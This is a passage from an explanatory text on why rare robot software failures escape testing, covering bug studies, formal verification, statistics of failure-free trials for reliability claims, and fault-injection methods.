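Timing defects also occur in today's robot software. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one in Navigation2, a widely used navigation package for ROS. When a new map arrived, a program released the memory that held the old one. If a laser scan arrived at the same moment, another part of the program tried to read the old map and crashed.

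Suppose such a program is vulnerable for ten microseconds in every second, and one scan a second arrives at a random moment. The chance of a crash is then 1 in 100,000 each second, or about one crash every 28 hours. A one-hour test has less than a 4% chance of triggering a crash. A hundred robots running together would produce a crash about every 17 minutes.

### Inputs that nobody tried

Some defects depend on an input that the programmer did not consider, rather than on timing. Another Navigation2 bug in the study by Chen and colleagues crashed the path-planning program when several moving obstacles approached the robot. A function that clears old obstacles from the map by tracing a line between two points failed because the points were the same. It could not handle a line of zero length, which a robot may not encounter until it has traced many others.

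The rare input can also be a command from a person. Chen and colleagues cite a 2019 case in which someone pressed "cancel" while a robot was navigating. The request crashed the control program, and the robot kept moving even after hitting an obstacle. Developers spend most of their testing time on tasks they want the robot to finish, so they may rarely test the cancel button.

Testers cannot try every combination of conditions. If a robot's surroundings vary in only 20 yes-or-no ways, such as whether the floor is wet or a door is open, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations. Testing each one once, at a minute per test, would take about two years.

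### State that builds up, and the Spirit rover

A program that behaves well for an hour may fail after a week because something inside it has been growing. NASA's Spirit rover landed on Mars in January 2004 and stopped communicating normally on its 18th Martian day. The rover stored data as files in flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. To use those files, its software loaded a directory of them into the rover's much smaller working memory.

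Files had been piling up in the rover's flash memory since the flight to Mars. Deleting old ones did not help, because the directory kept the space their entries had taken. Eventually the software ran out of working memory, and the computer reset. It reset more than 60 times, because on each restart it tried to load the same directory and ran out of memory again. The rover also stayed on at night, when it should have been saving its batteries. Engineers recovered it by commanding it to start without the flash memory, then deleted files and later reformatted the storage. Tests on Earth had not run long enough to accumulate so many files.

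Ordinary robots can fail in the same way. In a third Navigation2 bug from Chen and colleagues' study, a program kept a record of every request that another program had failed to answer, and never deleted these records. If such a program made ten failed requests a second, each record took up a kilobyte, and the robot had two gigabytes of memory free, it would run out after about 56 hours. Restarting the robot every evening would prevent the failure, so the bug could stay hidden until the robot ran through a long weekend without a restart.

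Running more short tests will not find a defect that appears only after long continuous operation. Ten thousand one-hour tests, each begun with a restart, would all pass, although they add up to more than a year of operation. Demonstrations miss the defect too, because teams usually restart the robot before visitors arrive.

### What bug studies find

Researchers have read large numbers of bug reports to test whether most robot bugs are as exotic as those on Pathfinder and Spirit. Chen and colleagues examined ten ROS projects with 1,402 closed bug reports. They used keyword searches and then read the reports to identify 364 "interaction bugs", which arise between components or between the robot and its surroundings, and analysed a random sample of 121 of them.

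| Where the cause lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 30 | Two programs use different names for the same message channel |
| Execution and timing | 30 | One part releases a map while another is reading it |
| Message formats | 17 | The sender leaves out part of an object's size |
| Other software interactions | 6 | Records of unanswered requests pile up |
| Hardware | 18 | Two controllers are in charge of the same joint |
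| Surroundings | 20 | The robot leaves an object's shape out of its collision check |

Software interactions within the robot account for the first four rows, or 68.6% of the sample. Hardware accounts for 14.9% and the surroundings for 16.5%. Many of these bugs would be hard to miss. For example, if one program publishes laser scans under a name that the mapping program does not recognise, the developer will find that there is no map the first time the robot runs. The bugs most likely to stay hidden are the 12 caused by poor synchronisation and the 3 caused by conditions in the surroundings that the developers had not foreseen. Together they make up only about an eighth of the 121 bugs in the sample.

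Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs*, studied 885 bugs from 80 projects for robots whose control relies on learned models. About 74% involved functions typical of these robots, such as reasoning about a scene, grasping, or learning from a simulated world, but only 13.3% had a cause specific to AI. The most common causes were variables with wrong or missing values (19.7%), missing or misused access checks (18.6%), and incorrect calls to other software (14%).

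In 104 cases, the visible symptom was unreliable output from the AI model. Liao and colleagues attribute 79 of these cases to ordinary programming mistakes, though an observer would probably blame the model's training. For instance, a model that receives a badly scaled image may give a bad answer without having learned anything wrong. Of the 885 bugs, 230 concerned the simulation software, which is one of developers' main tools for finding bugs.

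In *Crashing Simulated Planes is Cheap*, Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018) examined bugs that developers had fixed in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones and other vehicles. Most appeared under simple conditions that anyone could reproduce in a software simulation. This surprised the researchers and contradicted many roboticists' belief that such bugs would show up only in the field. Triggering the bugs often depended on the vehicle's settings and the form of its input, so a tester still had to choose the right ones. A minority needed special circumstances, such as a sensor that fails in flight.

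Together, these studies give good reason to run the easy tests first. They provide less evidence about the bugs that remain afterwards, because all three counted only bugs that somebody had already found. Liao and colleagues also excluded bugs unless they could reproduce them or the reports clearly documented how to do so. That rule probably removed many intermittent timing faults, which may be one reason concurrency mistakes make up only 1.9% of the causes in their study.

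Testing removes simple bugs much faster than hidden ones. Suppose a new robot has 90 simple bugs, each of which appears in 1 run in 100, and 10 hidden ones, each of which appears in 1 run in a million. The team makes 1,000 varied runs and fixes every bug it sees. The chance that any simple bug survives is about 0.4%, but all ten hidden bugs will probably survive. Almost all the bugs left in the finished robot are therefore hidden, even though 90% were simple at the start. This means the ArduPilot result can be correct and the worry about rare coincidences can still be justified.

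### When there is no faulty line to find

Once engineers understood the failures on Pathfinder and Spirit, they could change the setting or piece of code responsible. A learned policy may have nothing comparable to change, because its behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical weights, each of which affects its response to many inputs. The network can respond badly to one region of its possible inputs even when the program that runs it is correct.

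Suppose the delivery robot detects people with a neural network, and the network misses someone sitting in a wheelchair, under a pale blanket, against a white wall, in dim light. The training images may have contained too few similar scenes, or the network may have come to rely on something this scene lacks, such as visible legs. The fault is somewhere in the weights or the training data, not in an instruction a programmer wrote, and it may be impossible to locate.

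Such a region can be very hard to find. Suppose the network fails only when six features of a scene, such as brightness, distance and the person's height, each fall within a particular tenth of their range. If the features vary evenly and independently, the region contains one scene in a million. The proportion could be higher on a ward at night, where dim light and pale gowns may well occur together.

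Repairing a network is also less certain than repairing ordinary code. A programmer who corrects the line-tracing function can usually tell which other parts of the program use it, but retraining a network on more pictures of wheelchairs changes weights that also affect how it responds to trolleys and doorways, so the team has to repeat its earlier tests. Liao and colleagues' 13.3% may understate this kind of failure because they worked from bug reports and code changes, and a policy that misjudges one scene in ten thousand may never lead anyone to file a report.

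### What a proof added for Alice

After the race, the Caltech researchers asked whether they could prove that a corrected design would stay close to its planned path, instead of relying on more test driving. Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a model of a system meets a stated requirement in every case the model allows. Their method rests on three ideas.

The first is an open model, in which engineers specify the range of things the surroundings may do. For example, if a clock's rate can be wrong by a fraction $\rho$, then after a time $t$ it may read anything between $(1-\rho)t$ and $(1+\rho)t$, and the analysis has to cover that whole range. In the open model of Alice, braking commands and new paths from the planner could arrive at any moment.

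The second idea is the reach set, which contains every state the system can reach under the model, however unlikely. A design is safe if its reach set contains no unsafe state. In an open model of the delivery robot, where messages may be up to two seconds late and a person may step out at any time, the reach set includes the collision. An analysis that covers the whole set will find it, whether the coincidence happens once in a million runs or every day.

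For most realistic robots, no general procedure can compute the reach set exactly. Engineers therefore use the third idea, an invariant, which is a condition that holds in every reachable state. They prove one by showing that it is true at the start and that nothing the system can do from a state where it holds will make it false. A suitable invariant for a repaired delivery robot might be "The robot can always stop before it reaches any place where a person could be by then." As a position message ages, the area the person could have reached grows, so the planner has to slow the robot down to keep the condition true.

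Wongpiromsarn and colleagues used an invariant for Alice that limited both the van's distance from its path and how far its heading could differ from the path's direction. The heading limit is needed because a van at the edge of the permitted strip and pointing outwards will leave it a moment later. They also needed a minimum speed, because under the steering rule a van that is too slow cannot turn enough. With the invented value of $\delta$ used above, a steering angle of 0.3 radians requires at least 3 metres a second.

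They then checked the edges of this set of states and showed that the van's motion there never takes it outside the set. This check doesn't require solving the equations of motion. But the controller updates its commands only at intervals, so they also had to show that the van could not leave the set between updates.

The proof holds only under certain conditions. The controller must update often enough for the van's speed, the path must not turn too sharply for the length of its segments, and the brakes must not come on at low speed or stay on too long. In the merging test, Alice's planner had drawn sharp turns and its obstacle avoidance had kept braking the van at low speed. The conditions turned out to be the proof's most useful result, because they turned an unspoken assumption into a rule that the designer of the braking program could check.

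However, it did so with hindsight, because the researchers already knew that braking and the steering limit mattered and included both in the model. Mitra and colleagues argue that open models expose unforeseen interactions because designers must specify what each component may receive from the others. That is plausible, but finding the loop before the accident would have been stronger evidence for it than proving a corrected design afterwards.

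The size of the system is another obstacle. A model checker is a program that examines every reachable state of a model. It is well suited to finding timing defects because it can try every order of events, but the number of states multiplies with each component. Mitra and colleagues count 48 programs on Alice, and if each had only ten possible states, together they could have $10^{48}$. Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2008), in *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Vehicle System*, found it infeasible to check the whole vehicle this way, so they divided the system's requirements into requirements for its components and checked those separately.

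Checking components separately brings back the original danger, and Mitra and colleagues conclude from Alice that verifying components alone cannot guarantee safety. Dividing the work is reasonable only if someone also confirms that each component behaves as the others assume. Mitra and colleagues also describe a newer approach that uses ordinary simulations. If engineers can calculate how far two runs with nearly the same starting state may drift apart, one simulated run covers a "tube" of similar runs, and a finite number of tubes can cover every permitted starting state for a limited time. In 2013 this worked for models in which the same start always leads to the same run, but not yet for the models the delivery robot would need, which include unpredictable message delays.

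A complete proof applies only to the model, and the machine can differ from it. In the model of Alice, the controller reads the van's exact position and speed, while the real van estimated them from its sensors. The equations leave out skidding. They also limit the steering angle, while the real system limited the steering rate, although the researchers argue that this errs on the side of caution. The proof shows that the van stays near its path, but this prevents collisions only if the planner keeps every path far enough from obstacles. The van's program could also contain a typing mistake that the model does not.

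The mathematics may be wrong as well. Computer scientists once published an algorithm that lets several programs share a queue, along with a four-page summary of a proof that it was correct. A few years later, a master's student checking the proof by computer found mistakes in both the proof and the algorithm. Machine checking makes errors of reasoning much less likely, but it cannot detect a false assumption about the world. An engineer who assumes that the delivery robot's position messages always arrive on time could prove, with no errors in reasoning, that the robot never hits anyone under the original planner.

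## How many failure-free trials a reliability claim needs

A proof like the one for Alice applies only to a model of the machine. To learn about the machine itself, engineers can run it many times and count the failures. If they count none, the true failure rate may still be above zero, and how high it could plausibly be depends mostly on the number of runs.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a robot fails with probability $p$ on every run and the runs are independent. It then completes $n$ runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. A robot with a high failure rate would need a lot of luck to complete a long series, so a clean series is evidence against high values of $p$. By convention, statisticians rule out any value that would produce such a series less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out is the solution of

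$$(1-p)^n=0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. The rule works in both directions. A team that wants to claim a failure rate below $p$ needs about $3/p$ clean runs, and a team that has made $n$ clean runs can claim a failure rate of at most about $3/n$.

A record of 20 successes in 20 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 13.9%, or about one run in seven, since $1-0.05^{1/20}=0.139$.

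| Failure-free runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The hypothetical delivery robot, which fails once in a million runs, has a 99.9% chance of passing 1,000 demonstrations. Those successes would support only the claim that it fails at most about once in 330 runs. To support the claim that it fails at most once in a million runs, the hospital would need about 3 million runs without a failure, which would take one robot 82 years at 100 deliveries a day.

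A robot that fails once in a million runs on average would probably not pass a test that requires 3 million runs without a failure. It would fail three times on average, and its chance of a clean record is only 5%. To have a 90% chance of passing, a robot needs a failure rate about 28 times lower than the rate being claimed. A claim can still be supported if the robot fails during the test, but it takes more runs. With one failure, a claim of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 runs instead of 3,000, and with two it takes about 6,300.

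Some industries ask for 99% confidence, which replaces the 3 in the rule of three with 4.6. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the requirement as about 4,600 failure-free trials to claim a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and 46,000 to claim 1 in 10,000. Engineers ran the longer kind of test on the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, so the method is practical for moderate targets, at least when a computer can generate realistic trials.

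### What 95% confidence means

After 3,000 runs without a failure, an engineer might report "95% confidence that the robot fails less than once in 1,000 runs". *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this means the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5% if the true failure rate were above that limit. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the robot meets the limit, although it is natural to read it that way.

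Suppose 1,000 robot designs each go through a test in which 3,000 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that a design fails no more than once in 1,000 runs. Of these designs, 900 fail slightly more often than that, and the other 100 never fail. About 45 of the bad designs will pass by luck, along with all 100 good ones, so nearly a third of the designs that pass are over the limit. If only ten of the designs had been bad, almost every design that passed would have been good. A buyer cannot tell from the test alone which of these situations applies.

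A buyer may be more interested in how long the robot will keep working. Littlewood cites a simple Bayesian result for this. If a system has run for $t$ hours without failing, someone with no other evidence about it can claim only a 50:50 chance that it will run for another $t$ hours. After 1,000 clean deliveries, the hospital could claim an even chance of another 1,000. The robot's actual chance of completing another 1,000 is 99.9%, but the hospital doesn't have enough evidence to claim that.

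A reliability claim holds only for the operational profile of the test. Littlewood notes that engineers had no way to use test results from one environment to calculate a program's reliability in another.

### Targets that would take centuries to test

In 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a life-critical system that may fail with a probability of no more than $10^{-9}$ during a ten-hour mission. A system at that limit fails on average once in about $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.14 million years. Running several copies at once shortens the wait in proportion, but even 10,000 copies would take 114 years on average to produce one failure. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies, which would take 114,000 years.

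Even these figures understate the testing needed, because one failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. By the $3/p$ rule, 95% confidence would require about $3\times10^{10}$ hours without a failure, or some 340 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

Faster testing helps with some programs. If a program receives one input a month in normal use and a computer can test ten inputs a second, Butler and Finelli's target takes only 16 days. A robot's controller handles many inputs every second, so it has much less idle time to skip. (Engineers can also make rare failures more frequent in a simulator and then correct for having done so.)

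Self-driving cars have a less extreme target, but showing that they meet it would still take an enormous amount of driving. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, uses the American death rate for 2013 as its benchmark, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

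Later accounts of the RAND study quote different mileage totals, probably because the study answers three questions. The table gives the miles required for each.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no failures, that the rate is no higher than for human drivers | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
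| That the rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The estimate in the middle row takes so many miles because its precision depends on the number of deaths observed, and estimating the rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. The 11 billion miles in the bottom row give the company an 80% chance of recognising a car that is 20% safer than human drivers. If the car were only 5% safer, the same chance would require 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also give a figure of 5 billion miles for the 20% case, which lowers the chance to 50%. Zhao and colleagues use the 5 billion figure when they compare RAND's results with their own.

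The 275 million miles are a minimum, sufficient only if no fatal crash occurs. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have a 95% chance of being in at least one fatal crash over that distance. When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, less than 0.5% of that distance. Robotaxi fleets can accumulate far more miles in service, but those miles come too late to inform the initial decision to deploy them.

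A lower confidence level reduces the number of failure-free miles required. According to Kalra and Paddock, the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, the requirement would fall from 275 million miles to about 64 million, but a car with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 50% chance of passing.

### Why a record of fixes does not shorten the test

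A team that tests a robot for months will usually see failures, which become less frequent as the team fixes bugs. Reliability-growth models fit a curve to this improvement and extend it to predict the failure rate of the latest version. Engineers like these models because they can use the earlier failures as data instead of having to start testing again.

Butler and Finelli applied such a model to published data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. The fitted curve for the failure rate after $k$ fixes was

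$$\lambda_k\approx e^{\,0.236-1.415k},$$

which means that each fix cut the rate to about a quarter of its previous value. At ten inputs a second, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over ten hours corresponds to about $2.8\times10^{-15}$ per input. On this curve, the program would reach that level after 23 fixes.

But the team has to find the 23rd bug before it can fix it. If the curve is right, that bug would appear on average once in $10^{14}$ inputs, or once in 340,000 years of continuous running. For the six programs, the time needed to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. So the team would still need the long test, even if the model's predictions were perfect.

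Debugging brings diminishing returns long before that point. In failure data that Littlewood reproduces from a command-and-control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The bugs left by then rarely cause failures, so each takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less. About a third of the faults in a large set of IBM problem reports would each appear only once in about 5,000 years of use.

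Littlewood considers bad repairs an even more serious problem. A repair can introduce a new bug, and there is no limit to the harm that bug may do. A curve based on earlier versions will not show the bug until the new version fails. For safety-critical software, he therefore recommends treating the repaired program as new and counting only its failure-free running since the last repair.

These models can still help a team plan its work. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted several to 51 months of data on "disengagements", in which control passes from the car to a human driver, from Waymo, Google's former self-driving car project. The researchers found that the models could become valuable for planning tests once past forecasts had been checked for accuracy and their errors corrected for.

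In their later paper, Zhao and colleagues warn against using the same trend in disengagements as evidence of safety. Drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger, or miss a danger that happens to pass without harm. As a car improves, its driver may trust it more and pay less attention. Disengagements could then fall partly because the driver misses more of the car's mistakes.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

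The zero-failure bound does not account for anything a team learned before the test. For example, the team may have fitted a simple emergency stop that does not depend on machine learning and verified it thoroughly. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge in a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, which the assessor updates as results arrive.

A complete prior assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates, and few engineers could justify that much detail. When a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on that detail. A prior chosen for mathematical convenience can therefore make the conclusion more optimistic than anyone intended.

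Conservative Bayesian inference asks less of the assessor. In the road-testing version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states only two beliefs:

- There is a probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal, $\varepsilon$.
- The failure rate is certainly not below some tiny minimum, because a tyre or engine can always fail.

Infinitely many priors are consistent with these statements. The method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim being tested, which is that the failure rate is no higher than some limit $p$. If the test produces no failures, this prior puts all its probability on two failure rates. It gives probability $\theta$ to a rate of exactly $\varepsilon$, the highest rate that still meets the goal, and the rest to a rate just above $p$. Of all the rates that violate the claim, a rate just above $p$ is the most likely to produce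 a test with no failures.

After $n$ clean miles, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Setting this equal to 0.95 and solving for $n$ gives approximately

$$n\approx\frac{\ln\left(19\,\dfrac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)}{p-\varepsilon}.$$

In the paper's example, a company wants to show that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers, and its engineering goal is to make them 100 times safer. If the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the cars meet this goal, the company needs 69 million miles without a death, about a quarter of RAND's 275 million. The requirement rises to 273 million miles, almost exactly RAND's figure, if the assessor is 50% confident, and to 476 million if the assessor is only 10% confident.

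The method also works for ordinary robots. Suppose the delivery robot's engineers are 90% confident, for good reasons, that it fails no more than once in 10,000 runs. They could then claim a failure rate below one in 1,000 after about 830 failure-free runs instead of 3,000.

Most of the argument now depends on those good reasons. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver has accepted a remarkable claim before the car has driven a mile. At 95%, the formula requires no road testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial belief on simple backup systems that engineers can verify, and on how often similar systems with similar verification later turned out to be sound. This seems reasonable for an emergency stop, but a comparable history is much harder to find for a large learned policy.

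The method guards somewhat against wishful thinking, because with only these two beliefs, no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim of a failure rate below the engineering goal. It also gives failures heavy weight. For a stricter limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, an assessor who starts out 90% confident needs 3.9 billion miles if one death occurs, compared with 1.15 billion for a Bayesian who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. Under the most pessimistic prior in this case, a car that meets the goal would almost never kill anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that this car does not meet it.

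### When the runs are not independent

Every calculation so far assumes that runs are independent and that each has the same chance of failure. Suppose a different delivery robot fails every run on days when maintenance staff dim the corridor lights, and never fails otherwise. Staff dim the lights on a random one day in ten. A team tests the robot 300 times a day for ten days. It fails 10% of its runs on average, but has a 35% chance of completing all 3,000 without a failure. Because all runs on a given day have the same outcome, the team has only ten independent observations, and ten days without a failure cannot rule out failures on up to 26% of days.

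*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons to expect failures to cluster. A system may stay for some time in conditions it cannot handle. One failure may corrupt its internal data and cause the next. Conditions may also get steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into worse weather.

One extension of conservative Bayesian inference adds a number $\lambda$, the probability that a failure on one run is followed by a failure on the next. If the runs are independent, $\lambda$ equals the ordinary failure rate, $p$. If failures cluster, $\lambda$ is higher than $p$. Before the test, the assessor also states how likely clustering seems.

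In one example, the assessor starts with 75% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands, and wants to support a weaker claim of no more than once in 10,000. If the assessor has any suspicion of clustering, failure-free runs increase confidence at first, but beyond a certain point further runs reduce it.

In the extreme case of clustering, the first run determines all the others. If that run fails with probability $p$, the system completes $n$ clean runs with probability $1-p$, however large $n$ is. A system whose runs fail independently, each with a very low probability $\varepsilon$, completes them with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. After an enormous number of clean runs, perfect clustering therefore becomes the better explanation. In practice, this could mean that the tests were all easy in the same way, or that the test oracle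 missed the same failure every time.

Confidence does not fall in this way if the assessor thinks the system might have no faults, but it may never reach the required level. An assessor who is initially 70% confident that a system is fault-free, and thinks there is a 10% chance of clustering, can never be more than about 87.5% confident in the claim.

These worst-case results show that repeating similar runs cannot show whether those runs were informative. They do not mean that succeeding makes a robot less reliable. A hospital would learn more by spreading its tests across different wards, hours and weeks, and by having someone check the oracle.

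### When the software changes

Failure-free runs count only for the software version tested, so the count restarts with each update. If a team makes 100 runs a day and updates the robot every two weeks, no version gets more than 1,400 runs. Even if every run succeeds, the team cannot claim a failure rate much below 1 in 470 under Littlewood's rule, however many years it keeps testing.

Discarding all the earlier evidence seems wasteful when an update is small, so Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of that evidence can count toward the new version. In their example, the old version has just completed the 69 million clean miles needed to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. The table shows how many clean miles the new version needs to support the same claim.

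| Belief that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A 1% doubt about the update adds 19 million miles to the testing required. With a 20% doubt, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did. Zhao and colleagues explain why the requirement rises even though the team has more evidence than when it started. The assessor began with a 90% belief that the old version met a very strict goal, but has asserted only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. If the team has equally good reasons to believe that the new version meets the strict goal, it can start again from those reasons and needs only 69 million miles.

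The calculation is useful mainly because it shows how many extra failure-free trials are needed when engineers are uncertain about an update. They may be able to justify 99% confidence in a one-line change to an emergency stop. Even 80% could be hard to justify after retraining a neural network, because retraining has unpredictable side effects.

### How many trials learned policies get

Researchers who test learned policies on real robots run far fewer trials, because a person usually has to put the objects back after each one and large policies can be slow to run. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number of trials at 10 to 60 for each setting.

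The Toyota Research Institute ran 1,800 unusually careful real-world trials for *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). Its team trained general-purpose policies on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations and compared them with single-task policies. For the comparison, the team controlled the starting positions, ran the policies in random order and did not let the evaluators know which policy they were watching. Each policy had 50 trials per task in each set of conditions on real robots, and usually 200 in simulation.

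The team reports each success rate with a Bayesian distribution that treats all rates as equally likely before testing. 25 successes in 50 trials then give a 95% interval from about 37% to 63%. With four times as many trials and the same success rate, the interval is about half as wide, from 43% to 57%.

These intervals are wide enough to hide many real differences. On 16 simulated tasks from the training data, the general policy, after extra training on each task, was statistically better than the single-task policy on only three under normal conditions and on ten when the team changed the conditions. Pooling the tasks made the advantage clear in both cases. The team chose hard tasks, aiming for success rates near 50%, and says the relative rates matter more than the absolute ones.

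The intervals also apply to only one trained copy of each policy. Training again on the same data could produce a copy that behaves differently. After the evaluation, the team discovered a mistake in how it had scaled the training data, which may have affected some results. Correcting it would produce a new policy, which would need a new set of 50 trials per task.

Snyder and colleagues point out that a standard test with a fixed number of trials is valid only if researchers analyse the results once. Researchers with small budgets are often tempted to add a few trials and test again when a result is unclear. Suppose two policies are equally good, and a researcher tests for a difference after every ten trials, up to 50. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 14%.

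Their alternative, called STEP, lets researchers check the results after each pair of trials. The researchers first choose the acceptable risk of a false result and the maximum number of trials. At each check, they look up the two policies' success counts in a precomputed set of rules to decide whether to declare a winner or continue. The rules spread the acceptable risk over all the checks, so the total stays within the limit. If researchers reach the maximum without a clear result, they declare no winner.

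STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods. In one comparison across several tasks, it saved more than 160 simulated runs. It requires independent trials with starting conditions drawn from the same distribution, so it would not correct for the difference in lighting if a researcher tested one policy in the morning and the other in the evening.

Small differences between policies take many trials to detect under any stopping rule. A standard one-sided test needs about 300 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that succeeds 55% of the time from one that succeeds 45% of the time. Detecting rare failures takes far more trials. If Toyota had used all 1,800 of its real-world trials to test one policy on one task and seen no failures, the result would still have been compatible with a failure rate of one in 600.

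## Fault injection

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault, such as a late message or a stuck motor, to see how the rest of the system responds. In ordinary testing, the delivery robot would make a million runs on average before a late message coincided with a person stepping into its path. With fault injection, testers can cause the late message instead of waiting for one.

If testers delay the position message at the critical moment of every run, the robot fails whenever someone steps out, which raises its failure rate from one in a million runs to one in a thousand. Over 3,000 runs, the chance of at least one collision rises from 0.3% to 95%. The testers could also push a padded dummy into the corridor each time, and then every run would end in a collision. But to design that test, they would already have to suspect that a delayed message was dangerous when someone stepped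 out.

### The steps of a test

A fault-injection test has six steps:

1. Choose a fault model, a precise description of what goes wrong. For the delivery robot it could be "one position message arrives two seconds late".
2. Choose where and when to inject the fault. A small program between the position node and the planner could hold back a message at the critical moment.
3. Confirm that the fault took effect. The planner's own log should show the message arriving two seconds late.
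4. Let the robot carry on with its task.
5. Judge the run with a test oracle, such as a minimum distance between the robot and any person.
6. Replay the run with the same fault and starting conditions to check that the failure repeats.

The third step, confirming that the fault occurred, is easy to skip. Suppose a software update has renamed the channel that the planner reads, but the injector still delays messages on the old one. The planner receives every message on time, the robot passes every run, and the team wrongly concludes that the robot can cope with late messages. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), a framework for injecting faults into simulated robot arms, therefore distinguishes a "requested" fault from a "realized" one. If the records of a run cannot confirm that the requested fault occurred, the framework counts the test as invalid. It also checks whether the robot reached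 the situation in which the fault could matter, since a late message cannot cause a collision in an empty corridor.

Testers also need control runs in which the injector is connected but changes nothing. The injector itself might slow the messages, and without a control the team could blame the robot for a problem the test equipment caused.

### What testers inject

Testers can inject faults at any point between the robot's sensors and its wheels or hands.

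| Where | Typical faults | Example on the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | No reading, noise, slow drift, a wrong scale | The laser scanner stops reporting |
| Messages | Late, missing or corrupted data | A person's distance arrives as an impossible number |
| Motors and joints | Weak, stuck or loose parts, extra friction | One wheel motor loses half its force |
| Power | Falling voltage, total loss | The robot shuts down in a doorway |
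| Instructions | A missing object, swapped roles | "Kitchen to ward 4" becomes "ward 4 to kitchen" |
| Status reports | A step reports success but is incomplete | The robot logs a delivery it did not make |

*Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) presents FailBench, a simulator for household robots that includes many of the physical faults in the table. Each of its faults begins suddenly or develops gradually, and testers can set its severity from minor to critical. The last row comes from *BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026), which describes tests of robots directed by language models. Some of the faults injected in those tests produce a report of success after an incomplete step, to test whether the model checks the result for itself.

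An injected fault may not behave like the real fault it is meant to represent. In *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors*, Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) argue that adding random noise to a robot arm's commands, the simplest way to imitate wear, is unrealistic because a real arm's errors depend on its position and recent movements. One cause is backlash, the play between worn gear teeth. When a joint reverses direction, the motor has to turn through the gap before the arm moves. If the gap is one degree wide, the end of a 60-centimetre arm lags by about a centimetre after each reversal, an error that random noise does not reproduce.

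The RoboStress benchmark uses established models of friction, backlash, flexing joints and errors in compensating for gravity. It combines them into seven scenarios, such as a heavy load or a worn elbow. The researchers still had to choose the severity of each effect, but results on real hardware suggest that such errors matter. When policies were allowed to correct for the errors of the arm they controlled, average success rose by more than 30 percentage points on each of two physical arms with different histories of use.

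### Abnormal messages in 17 autonomy systems

Over five years, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University fed abnormal inputs to 17 autonomy systems, robots and robotics libraries. The systems included humanoids, industrial arms, and uncrewed vehicles for land, sea and air. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) reports that the engineers found hundreds of bugs and analysed more than 150.

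Their tool, ASTAA (Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures), builds on Ballista, an earlier tool that called the functions of operating systems and other software with values that programmers tend to forget, such as the largest possible integer. Most of the 30 systems in the Ballista project mishandled more than 10% of the tests, and the team found 57 functions that could crash an entire operating system with one bad call.

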